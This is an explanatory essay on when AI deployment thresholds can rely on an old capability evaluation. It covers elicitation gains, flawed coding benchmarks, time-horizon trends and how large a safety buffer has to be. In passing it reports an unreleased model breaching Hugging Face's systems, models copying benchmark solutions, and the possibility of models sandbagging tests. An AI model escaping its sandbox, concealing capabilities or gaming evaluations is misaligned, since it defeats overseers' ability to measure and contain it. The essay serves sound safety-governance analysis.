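# When AI deployment thresholds can stand without a fresh capability evaluation

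## What deployment thresholds are and what keeps them in force

A deployment threshold is a rule that ties the release of an AI model to what tests show the model can do. The companies that build the most capable models write their own. A typical threshold allows general release of a model that gives little help with a task such as making a biological weapon, and requires stronger protections for one that gives a lot. The release decision relies on a test from a particular date but stays in force for months or years, while people find new uses for the model, build tools around it and design better tests. The companies' policies only partly specify how long a decision can rest on an old result.

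Suppose parents check how high their two-year-old can reach. This is a capability evaluation, a test of what someone or something can do in an area where the ability could cause serious harm. The parents decide that once she can reach the worktop, they will keep the knives in a locked drawer. Reaching the worktop is the capability threshold, the stated level of ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary, and the locked drawer is the safeguard. The deployment threshold is the house rule that she may play in the kitchen as long as the worktop is out of reach, and after that only with the drawer locked.

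OpenAI went through the same steps in 2026 with a model named Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, it concluded from additional evaluations that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the rule for that level in its policy comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI does not release a model at the lower level, "High", until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development.

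OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of these safeguards. Work involving Astra must run in strictly isolated computing environments. When the model uses tools, detectors inspect its internal activity at every step of its output. If a top-priority alarm goes off and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

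*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes alternatives to capability thresholds. Compute thresholds are based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Risk thresholds cap the estimated probability and size of a harm, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour, but AI has no comparable record of past failures to base estimates on. Outcome thresholds are based on whether the model would uniquely enable a specified intolerable event. Capability thresholds have become the most common type because capability is more closely related to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. The Forum concedes that capability thresholds can fail to account for how people use a system after release. This weakness grows with time because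 use keeps changing after the test.

### Where the policies came from, and which versions are in force

These policies generally take the form "if a model has this capability, then these safeguards must be in place". METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy on September 19 of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later.

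By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and nine addressed when or how often to test. The policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not address test timing, so a permission granted under them has no set date for review. Only seven of the twelve policies stated an intention to draw out a model's full ability during testing.

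Lawmakers have begun to require threshold frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds. But companies still set and revise most thresholds themselves.

| Developer | Policy | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 15, 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) |
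| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.0, in METR's list of December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | No version number in METR's list |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | No version number in METR's list |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | No version number in METR's list |
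| xAI | Risk Management Framework | No version number in METR's list |

The last five rows are a year old and some may have changed. Such policies can change quickly. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth since February 2026.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, in which it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". On August 18, the company wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI still judged Astra against version 2, as indicated by the announcement's link to *Our updated Preparedness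 Framework* (2025), the notice that introduced that version.

No successor seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so version 2 is best treated as the version in force. But practice has gone beyond it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, describes new requirements such as safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use). It also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

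### Permissions and restrictions

A permission is a decision to let a developer deploy a model under given safeguards. A restriction is a decision to withhold a model or one of its functions, or to require stronger safeguards. Whether a permission may rest on an old test is a separate question from whether a restriction may, and asking only if the test is "still valid" can easily confuse the two.

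The two-year-old shows why the answers differ. If she reached the worktop in January, she can reach it in June, but if she failed in January, she may still reach it in June. A successful attempt proves that the ability exists, while a failed one shows only that this particular attempt did not bring it out. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing time per task. A released model does not grow as a child does, since its weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) stay the same until somebody retrains it. But just as a child can fetch a chair to reach higher, users often find ways to get more out of an unchanged model.

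It also matters whether a decision rests on a measurement. Many rest instead on a default, an assumption that applies when nobody has a test result. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | Rests on a measurement | Rests on a default |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Tests put the model below the threshold. With age the result may become false, and the error falls on the dangerous side. | No rule called for a test. There is no result to go stale, but the assumption that such models are harmless can fail, and nothing prompts anyone to check. |
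| Restriction | Tests put the model above the threshold. The ability remains, but the danger may shrink as defences improve. The cost of error is mostly lost benefit. | Nobody has shown that the model is below the threshold. Age cannot weaken a finding that never existed, but "not yet tested" becomes a poorer reason every month. |

Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 is a measured permission. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that the model did not cross its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A result that was already close to the threshold when the model was tested can soon go out of date.

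Permissions by default are easier to overlook. If a regulator or company examines only models above a certain amount of training compute, every smaller model gets through untested. The Frontier Model Forum points out that better algorithms may allow developers to build high-risk systems with less compute than people previously believed, so the compute cutoff gradually lets through models it was meant to catch. A policy's wording can have a similar effect. Amazon's policy, as METR quotes it, applies safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, which, read literally, means that a model nobody has tested properly needs no safeguards.

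Astra came under both kinds of restriction within a month. On August 7, OpenAI imposed extra monitoring although it had only preliminary evidence that the model might be at the Critical level. This is precautionary classification, which means treating a model as above a threshold because tests cannot show that it is below. By September 1, further evaluations had found that Astra was at the Critical level. Anthropic's pause of November 30 is also a default restriction, because it does not depend on any one model having failed a test. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause covers the general release of new advanced models, so that safety and security measures can keep up with development.

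Restrictions also have drawbacks. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work before long, including defence against other models. If that is right, withholding a cyber-capable model from everyone also deprives defenders of it. But a restriction based on outdated evidence can usually be lifted, with the loss limited to the benefits forgone in the meantime, whereas an outdated permission can lead to an irreversible catastrophe. Old evidence is therefore a stronger reason to reopen a permission than to lift a restriction.

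### Three things that can go out of date

A finding about whether a model meets a threshold can lag behind events even when it is new. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, quotes two Anthropic documents issued a day apart in November 2026. Both concern the company's threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. The first, on the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, said that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. The second, a stock-market filing, said the company had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, and if the quotations are accurate, Anthropic made that determination without waiting for a current model to test positive.

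The threshold can also change while the model stays the same. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Any resulting change in a model's status was not based on a test result. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" in its AI research threshold meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic regarded this as a minor edit, but anyone who had tested a model against the productivity reading would have measured the wrong thing and would need to check whether the old result still applied. Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists both thresholds among the changes since the previous report.

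Thresholds can also shift without any edit if they are defined by comparison with other tools. Meta's thresholds, in the text METR quotes, depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model could drop below one because a competitor released something equally capable. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline. It defines its High level for biology by the help a model gives a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a model above the line stays above it however good other tools become. Neither choice is obviously right. A fixed baseline may keep a restriction in force after it has stopped protecting anyone, and a moving one lets each developer's release weaken the case for restraint at the next. Much of OpenAI's text dates back to 2023, and the company's models are now approaching or crossing the thresholds it first set out, according to The Free Press Journal's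 *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Safeguards also go out of date. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its November account of the breach, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely solely on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment) to contain highly capable models. Until then, the company had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or use of a model with tools.

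Filters against misuse need similar attention because people keep inventing jailbreaks, prompts that get around them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The company compared it with the results of reward programmes in which outsiders attacked its biological-weapons filters between April and September 2026. For a model already above its threshold, this kind of check is more useful than another capability test, because the developer already knows the model has the dangerous capability and needs to know whether the filters still work.

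### An invented model

Suppose a developer has a model named Larch and rates its cyber ability by the longest job it can reliably complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The capability threshold is 16 hours. In January the developer tests Larch and finds that it can complete jobs of up to 2 hours. Larch's safety buffer is its distance below the threshold, which is three doublings (2, 4, 8, 16), or log₂(16/2) = 3.

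The developer releases Larch in February with ordinary safeguards, based on a measurement of the model. It withholds by default one function that would let Larch work unattended inside customers' networks, because it has never tested the model in that setting.

Nobody tests Larch again. By September, customers have connected it to better software tools and learned to split long jobs into pieces it can handle, and outside researchers have published a harder and more realistic cyber test. The weights and the threshold have not changed since January. The recorded figure is still 2 hours, but it describes the model with January's tools and prompts.

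## How a capability evaluation goes out of date

An evaluation goes stale when it loses value as evidence after the test. Time alone does not make it stale. Larch's January result lost value because of what customers and outside researchers did afterwards. An evaluation can go stale because the developer changes the model, people learn to get more out of the model, the world around it changes, or the test proves faulty or can no longer measure the capability.

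### The developer changes the model

A little extra training can make an old result out of date. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, for hacking exercises. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of examples, and it usually costs far less than the original training. The paper compared the two versions on NYU CTF Bench, a set of "capture the flag" puzzles in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden string. Both versions did poorly, but the fine-tuned one solved 7.7% of the puzzles at the first attempt, almost four times the original's 2.0%. With two attempts, the figures were 9.6% and 3.0%.

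Developers can retest a model after retraining it themselves, but they have less control over what customers and thieves do with it. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic left a safety margin in case someone modified a model through its fine-tuning products or stole it in the months after testing. It admitted that these effects are very difficult to estimate.

### People get more out of the same model

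The first broad attempt to measure gains after training came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They looked at techniques such as better prompts, web browsers and scaffolding, which is software around a model that organises its work into steps. Different papers had tested these techniques on different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

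1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its performance without the technique.
2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that would produce the second result without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, is one example. A version with 300 million parameters (weights) that generated a million candidate solutions per problem did better than a version with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand, even though the larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train.

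| Technique | Gain, in multiples of training compute | Further training needed, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| An agent made of several copies of the model, with memory | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Access to a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
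| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. When a technique needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Many people who could never afford to train a leading model can therefore still improve one.

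The individual figures are unreliable. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose results they used had reasons to choose tests that favored their techniques. The ratio also becomes meaningless when extra training barely helps on a task. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting (submitting the most common of many answers), a simple calculation gave a gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics test, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of their estimates are implausibly high. Multiplying the gains together is also invalid, since two techniques may fix the same weakness. Developers now use most of these techniques routinely, so a model tested today probably already has much of the benefit.

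More recently, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments on what happens when an unchanged model gets more computing at run time. The team, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, used three simple methods: they gave models a larger budget of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), replaced older parts of long sessions with summaries so that models could keep working beyond their normal memory limit, and let them submit up to 999 answers to a task. Six models took the five main tests, with five runs per task in which the model learned whether each answer was correct and five in which it did not.

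| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

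The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The differences between the tests matter more. On some tests, the usual budget is already enough to show nearly all the capability these methods can elicit, while on others it misses a lot.

Cybersecurity belongs to the second group. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit. On a simulated network attack with 32 stages and a limit of 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving at the limit. If a score is still rising at the token limit, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

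Newer models also tended to achieve more at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A budget adequate for one generation may therefore be too small for the next. A developer that sticks to the old budget to keep results comparable will underestimate its newest models most.

How far these gains carry over to misuse depends on whether the user can check the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it did not. Hackers often get this feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or fails. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may have to wait weeks to learn whether an attempt worked. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit if any of the submitted answers was correct, which overstates the help to a user who cannot tell the right answer from the wrong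 ones. But they deliberately kept their methods simple, and a determined attacker would try harder.

More spending helps with some kinds of security work more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI agents on Cybench, an offensive test, and BOTS v1, a defensive test in which agents must find relevant evidence in security data. Success on Cybench rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with roughly a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek models used. If this pattern holds more widely, cheaper computing will help attackers more directly than defenders, but two tests are weak evidence for that.

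Nobody has a good way to estimate how fast fine-tuning and elicitation improve a fixed model. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new comprehensive assessment once a model had become "notably more capable", which meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. A fourfold increase in effective compute is a performance gain as large as that from four times the training compute. Anthropic counted the fine-tuning and elicitation improvements in calendar months because it had no metric for them. The policy refers to the survey by Davidson and colleagues for this category. Judging by that survey, a single good technique could improve a model more than a fourfold increase in training compute, and it could appear in the first week of the six months.

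### The world around the model changes

How dangerous a model is also depends on what people can connect it to and what protections they face. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that better scaffolding or new kinds of attack may call for stronger safeguards even if the model's own capabilities stay constant. The paper doesn't try to measure this, but Davidson and colleagues mention researchers who connected an AI system to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals. Even a recent written chemistry exam would be poor evidence about such a set-up. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI changed its view of how much protection a sandbox gives.

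Falling prices can have a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at large budgets indicate what well-funded groups could do, and results at small budgets indicate what people with fewer resources could do. Suppose an attack needs 50 million tokens and only a rich organisation can pay for them. If the price falls by 90%, many more people can afford the same attack with the same model. A developer who recorded how success rises with the budget, rather than a single score, can use the old data to assess the new situation.

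Better defences may reduce the danger more in some fields than in others. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It left open whether capabilities such as cyber operations would need stronger safeguards, partly because defenders might use the same abilities. If Anthropic was right, an old restriction is more likely to become unnecessary in cybersecurity than in biology.

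### The test itself decays

Coding tests are the best-documented case. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, in August 2024. The model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it isn't shown. OpenAI tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework, so a faulty test can affect safety decisions as well as advertising.

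In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the test had reached a limit. The auditors selected 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't mention.

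About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. A model with no inside knowledge of the test could hardly score above 84%, so the flawed problems probably caused part of the apparent slowdown near 81%.

OpenAI first suspected that models had seen the test problems in training when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the company considered almost impossible. It then used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some problems, which means they had seen those problems in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

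Unfair tests make a model look weaker than it is and leaked answers make it look stronger, so evaluators can't tell from the score alone which error is larger. Underestimating the model is the dangerous error when the score is used to permit deployment.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on the new test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, describes two reviews of the tasks. In the first, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and AI agents and a researcher examined these and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. In the second, software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation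 less than five months after making it.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, and a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. One possible reason is that some tests check too little and pass incomplete solutions. This was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of all tasks. Another possible reason is that models copy solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The audit also casts some doubt on the gain of only 0.3 points that McFadyen and colleagues found on this test, because extra computing doesn't help with a task that rejects correct answers.

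The software used to run an evaluation may change even when the tasks stay the same. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page of its own results, now labels the test "Flawed" and mentions a significant upgrade to the scaffold in February 2026. Anyone comparing a January score with one from March needs to know about that upgrade.

Whether a fault in a test undermines an old result depends on when the fault arose. If answers leak onto the internet after a model has finished training, its earlier score is still valid, but the developer can no longer use the test on later models. If a task was faulty from the start, discovering the fault weakens every past result that relied on the task, including results that support permissions already in force.

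Saturation mostly affects future tests. A test is saturated when models solve nearly everything in it, so it cannot separate a strong model from a much stronger one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, could only place Astra's time horizon for one ability between 8 minutes and 1 hour, because the model had solved nearly all the tasks.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Stelling and colleagues warn that advanced systems might conceal dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging, but they don't estimate how often this happens. Sandbagging would be worse than a faulty task, because the developer could repeat the test every month and get the same reassuring result.

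### How fast models improve

The most common measure of the speed of progress is the length of tasks that models can complete. METR researchers, among them Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time human experts typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and then ran models on the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024.

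In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks with a larger one and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The old tasks had given 109 days for the same period, so changing the tasks made progress look about a fifth faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

METR (2026) explains in a note on the time horizon's limitations that a 4-hour horizon does not mean people can hand over all tasks shorter than 4 hours. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the test tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, and that agents did worse on messier tasks.

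These caveats apply more to office work than to attacks. A company can't use an accountant who gets half the accounts wrong, but a criminal who can try again may accept a method that fails half the time. At that rate, three independent attempts give a 7 in 8 chance of at least one success. But the time horizon doesn't measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon, and a developer should not assume that a model's ability to help doubles at the same rate.

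METR's trend also spans successive models, so it describes a model line, a series of updated models that a developer offers under one name and perhaps one permission. A line improves through new training, better tools and better elicitation, while a fixed model, whose weights stay the same, improves only through tools and elicitation. Applying an 89-day doubling time to a fixed model would probably greatly overstate its progress. It would be more dangerous to assume that a line improves as slowly as a fixed model, and that mistake is easy to make if customers see the same product name all year.

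### The loss of confidence in a formula

A simple formula can show how much this difference matters. Let m be the margin between the test result and the capability threshold, measured in doublings. Let μ be the expected gain per month, also in doublings, and t the number of months since the test. After t months, the model's expected position is μt above the test result, and it has reached the threshold if its true position is at least m above it. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with standard deviation s(t), the chance that the model has passed the threshold is

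P(t) = Φ((μt − m) / s(t)), with s(t)² = 0.5 + 0.04t.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−2) is about 2%.

The 0.5 is the error in the test itself. It gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings, or a factor of 1.6. Larch's measured figure is 2 hours, so there is roughly a two in three chance that the true figure lies between 1.2 and 3.3 hours. The 0.04 adds a little uncertainty every month.

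Larch's threshold is 16 hours, so m is 3. Suppose the ability of a model line doubles every four months (μ = 0.25 per month) and that of a fixed model doubles every year (μ = 1/12 per month).

| Months since the test | Chance that the model line has passed the threshold | Chance that the fixed model has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near zero | Near zero |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 13% | 0.5% |
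| 12 | 50% | 2% |
| 18 | 91% | 9% |

If Larch's weights have not changed since January, the old result is still fairly reliable in September. If the developer has been updating the model under the same name, the chance that it has crossed the threshold by then is about one in eight, and four months later it is one in two. The risk rises slowly at first and then very quickly, so a developer who has had no trouble for six months can't conclude that the next six will be as safe.

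All the inputs are assumptions. The four-month doubling time is between METR's recent estimate of about three months and its older estimate of seven. The chance for the model line after a year would be 87% instead of 50% if the doubling time were 89 days, and 10% if it were seven months. The yearly doubling for a fixed model is a guess, and Davidson and colleagues listed the speed of such gains as a question for future research.

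A poor test can do as much damage as several months of delay, because it can overstate the starting margin. Suppose the testers in January gave Larch too small a budget, and with a larger one it could have managed 4-hour jobs. The true margin is then 2 doublings. The chance that the line has reached the threshold after six months rises from 4% to 28%, and the chance that the fixed model has reached it after a year rises from 2% to 16%. Deciding how much distance to leave for such errors is part of setting the safety buffer.

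The formula also treats the monthly rate as known, with small independent errors around it. If the rate is wrong, the error grows in the same direction every month, and 0.04t is too small. The formula also has no term for changes in the world. Better defences might raise the level at which a model becomes dangerous, and cheaper computing might lower it, without changing the measured hours.

Sudden jumps are a more serious problem, because the formula assumes steady progress. The forum post on Astra gives an example. An earlier study by the same researchers measured the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast, from data up to April 2026, was that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Months later, the forum post put Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough, but even its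 lower end is about twice the forecast for 2028.

Astra was a new model, so this was a jump in a model line. A fixed model could also jump if someone published a much better scaffold, and the same scaffold might improve many released models in the same week. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a scaffold adds two doublings to Larch within the year. The chance that Larch has passed the threshold after 12 months then rises from 2% to 7%, and most of that risk comes from the jump. The jump could come in any month, including the first after the test.

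## How large a safety buffer has to be

Larch's capability threshold is 16 hours, but a developer that waits for a 16-hour result before acting may well act too late. The model may have improved since its last test, and the test may have understated what it could do. Developers therefore choose an alert threshold, a lower test result at which they begin to act. The safety buffer is the distance between the two thresholds. If Larch's developer sets its alert threshold at 4 hours, the buffer is 4x, or two doublings.

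The buffer has to cover the growth in ability before the next result arrives, random error in the test, and any ability the testers failed to bring out. Growth depends on how long the developer waits. Random error can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is, and adding tasks to the test reduces this error. Missed ability always makes the model look weaker, and repeating the same test won't reveal it.

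### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic planned to have the tests trigger below the level of real concern, and aimed for a buffer of 6x.

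The arithmetic works like this:

1. Set the alert level at 1 unit of effective compute, so the dangerous level is 6.
2. A model is tested just below 1. It doesn't trigger the alert, and training continues.
3. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, when the model is just below 4.
4. This test triggers the alert. Unless the stronger protections are ready, Anthropic pauses training. The dangerous level is still 6/4 = 1.5 times away.

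With this scheme, nobody has to guess how fast the model will improve. However fast training goes, the model's effective compute can't grow more than 4x between tests, provided that Anthropic measures that compute correctly and tests on time.

But the remaining 1.5x has to cover test error, missed ability, and any training Anthropic wanted to continue while a test was under way. Suppose the test error, measured in effective compute, is as large as the error assumed for Larch in hours, about 0.7 doublings. A factor of 1.5 is only 0.58 doublings, so a model that has grown by the full 4x has about a 20% chance of already being over the line. Reducing that to 5% would take a total buffer of about 9x.

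Testing more often would also help. With a test at every doubling, the 6x buffer would shrink to 3x instead of 1.5x, and the 20% would fall to about 1%. Anthropic thought higher danger levels might require tests at every doubling or a wider buffer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, suggests a lighter test at each doubling.

New elicitation techniques are harder to plan for. Anthropic intended its testers to use the best techniques known at the time, so only techniques invented later would use up the buffer. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. One new technique of that size would use up the remaining 1.5x several times over.

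The 6x figure also looks more exact than it was. To test whether a model could operate and spread without human help, Anthropic planned tasks that would each take an expert 2 to 8 hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it triggered the alert if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic described the 50% mark as conservative and said it implemented the buffer. But converting a pass rate into a multiple of compute requires testing models of several sizes to see how the rate rises.

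The result of ten tries also depends heavily on chance. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will fail ten independent attempts in a row about 35% of the time.

If Anthropic discovered after release that it had underestimated a model, and that the model could pass the tests, it would stop deploying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Because of the buffer, it expected that it usually wouldn't need to withdraw the model from existing customers.

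Later versions were less exact. By May 2025, Anthropic had doubled the interval between tests to six months and replaced the 6x buffer with its looser margin for fine-tuning and theft. This may be more honest than giving a precise figure with little evidence for it, but outsiders can no longer check whether the buffer matches that interval.

### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) explicitly ties the buffer to the time between full assessments. For each of its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold meant to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company can base this threshold on test results, expert opinion and other information.

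Under this definition, the right alert threshold depends on the testing schedule. A developer who tests once a year may need a lower threshold than one who tests every month. Google conducts a full assessment before the first external release of a new model, then decides whether later versions have changed enough to need another. It doesn't give an interval in months, so if a model stays on the market unchanged, nobody can say how long the buffer has to last.

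When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level rather than automatically treating it as dangerous. Google also brings in internal and external experts as needed and draws up a response plan. Most plans will centre on stronger safeguards.

Google says it "may" run its early warning tests more often, or adjust the alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. These are the right remedies, since more frequent testing shortens the wait between tests and adjusting the thresholds widens the buffer. But Google doesn't commit to either, or specify how much faster progress would have to be before it acts.

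The allowance for missed ability can differ between fields. Google warns that outsiders may put far more effort into getting dangerous help from a model than its own staff put into testing, so its tests need to be conservative. For AI research, Google doesn't expect any other group to try significantly harder than it does, and it can also look at how much its models have sped up its own work. For both reasons, the allowance can probably be smaller there.

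### Calculating the buffer

The previous section started with a margin and calculated the chance that a model had passed the threshold. A developer setting an alert threshold has the opposite problem. It knows how much risk it will tolerate and how long it will wait, and it needs the margin. Let τ be the wait in months until the next result:

1. Choose the tolerated risk and look up z, the number of standard deviations that leaves this much probability in the upper tail. For 5%, z is about 1.64.
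2. Multiply z by s(τ), the uncertainty after τ months.
3. Add the expected growth, μτ.

The required buffer, in doublings, is

m = μτ + z·s(τ), with s(τ)² = 0.5 + 0.04τ as before.

Suppose ability doubles every four months and the next result is six months away. The expected growth is 6/4 = 1.5 doublings. The uncertainty is √0.74, or 0.86 doublings, and multiplying it by 1.64 gives 1.41 doublings. Adding this to the expected growth gives 2.91 doublings, a buffer of about 7.5x.

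| Ability doubles every | 3-month wait | 6-month wait | 12-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 5.0x | 11x | 53x |
| 4 months | 4.1x | 7.5x | 25x |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 4.8x | 10x |
| 12 months (the guess for a fixed model) | 2.9x | 3.8x | 6.2x |

These multiples apply to the length of jobs in hours. They can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6x, which applied to effective compute.

With a doubling every four months and a six-month wait, Larch's alert threshold should be 16/7.5, or about 2.1 hours. Its January result of 2 hours is just below that. With a 12-month wait, the threshold would be only 39 minutes, which Larch had already far exceeded in January. Whether a model's score calls for action therefore depends on when the developer promises to evaluate it again.

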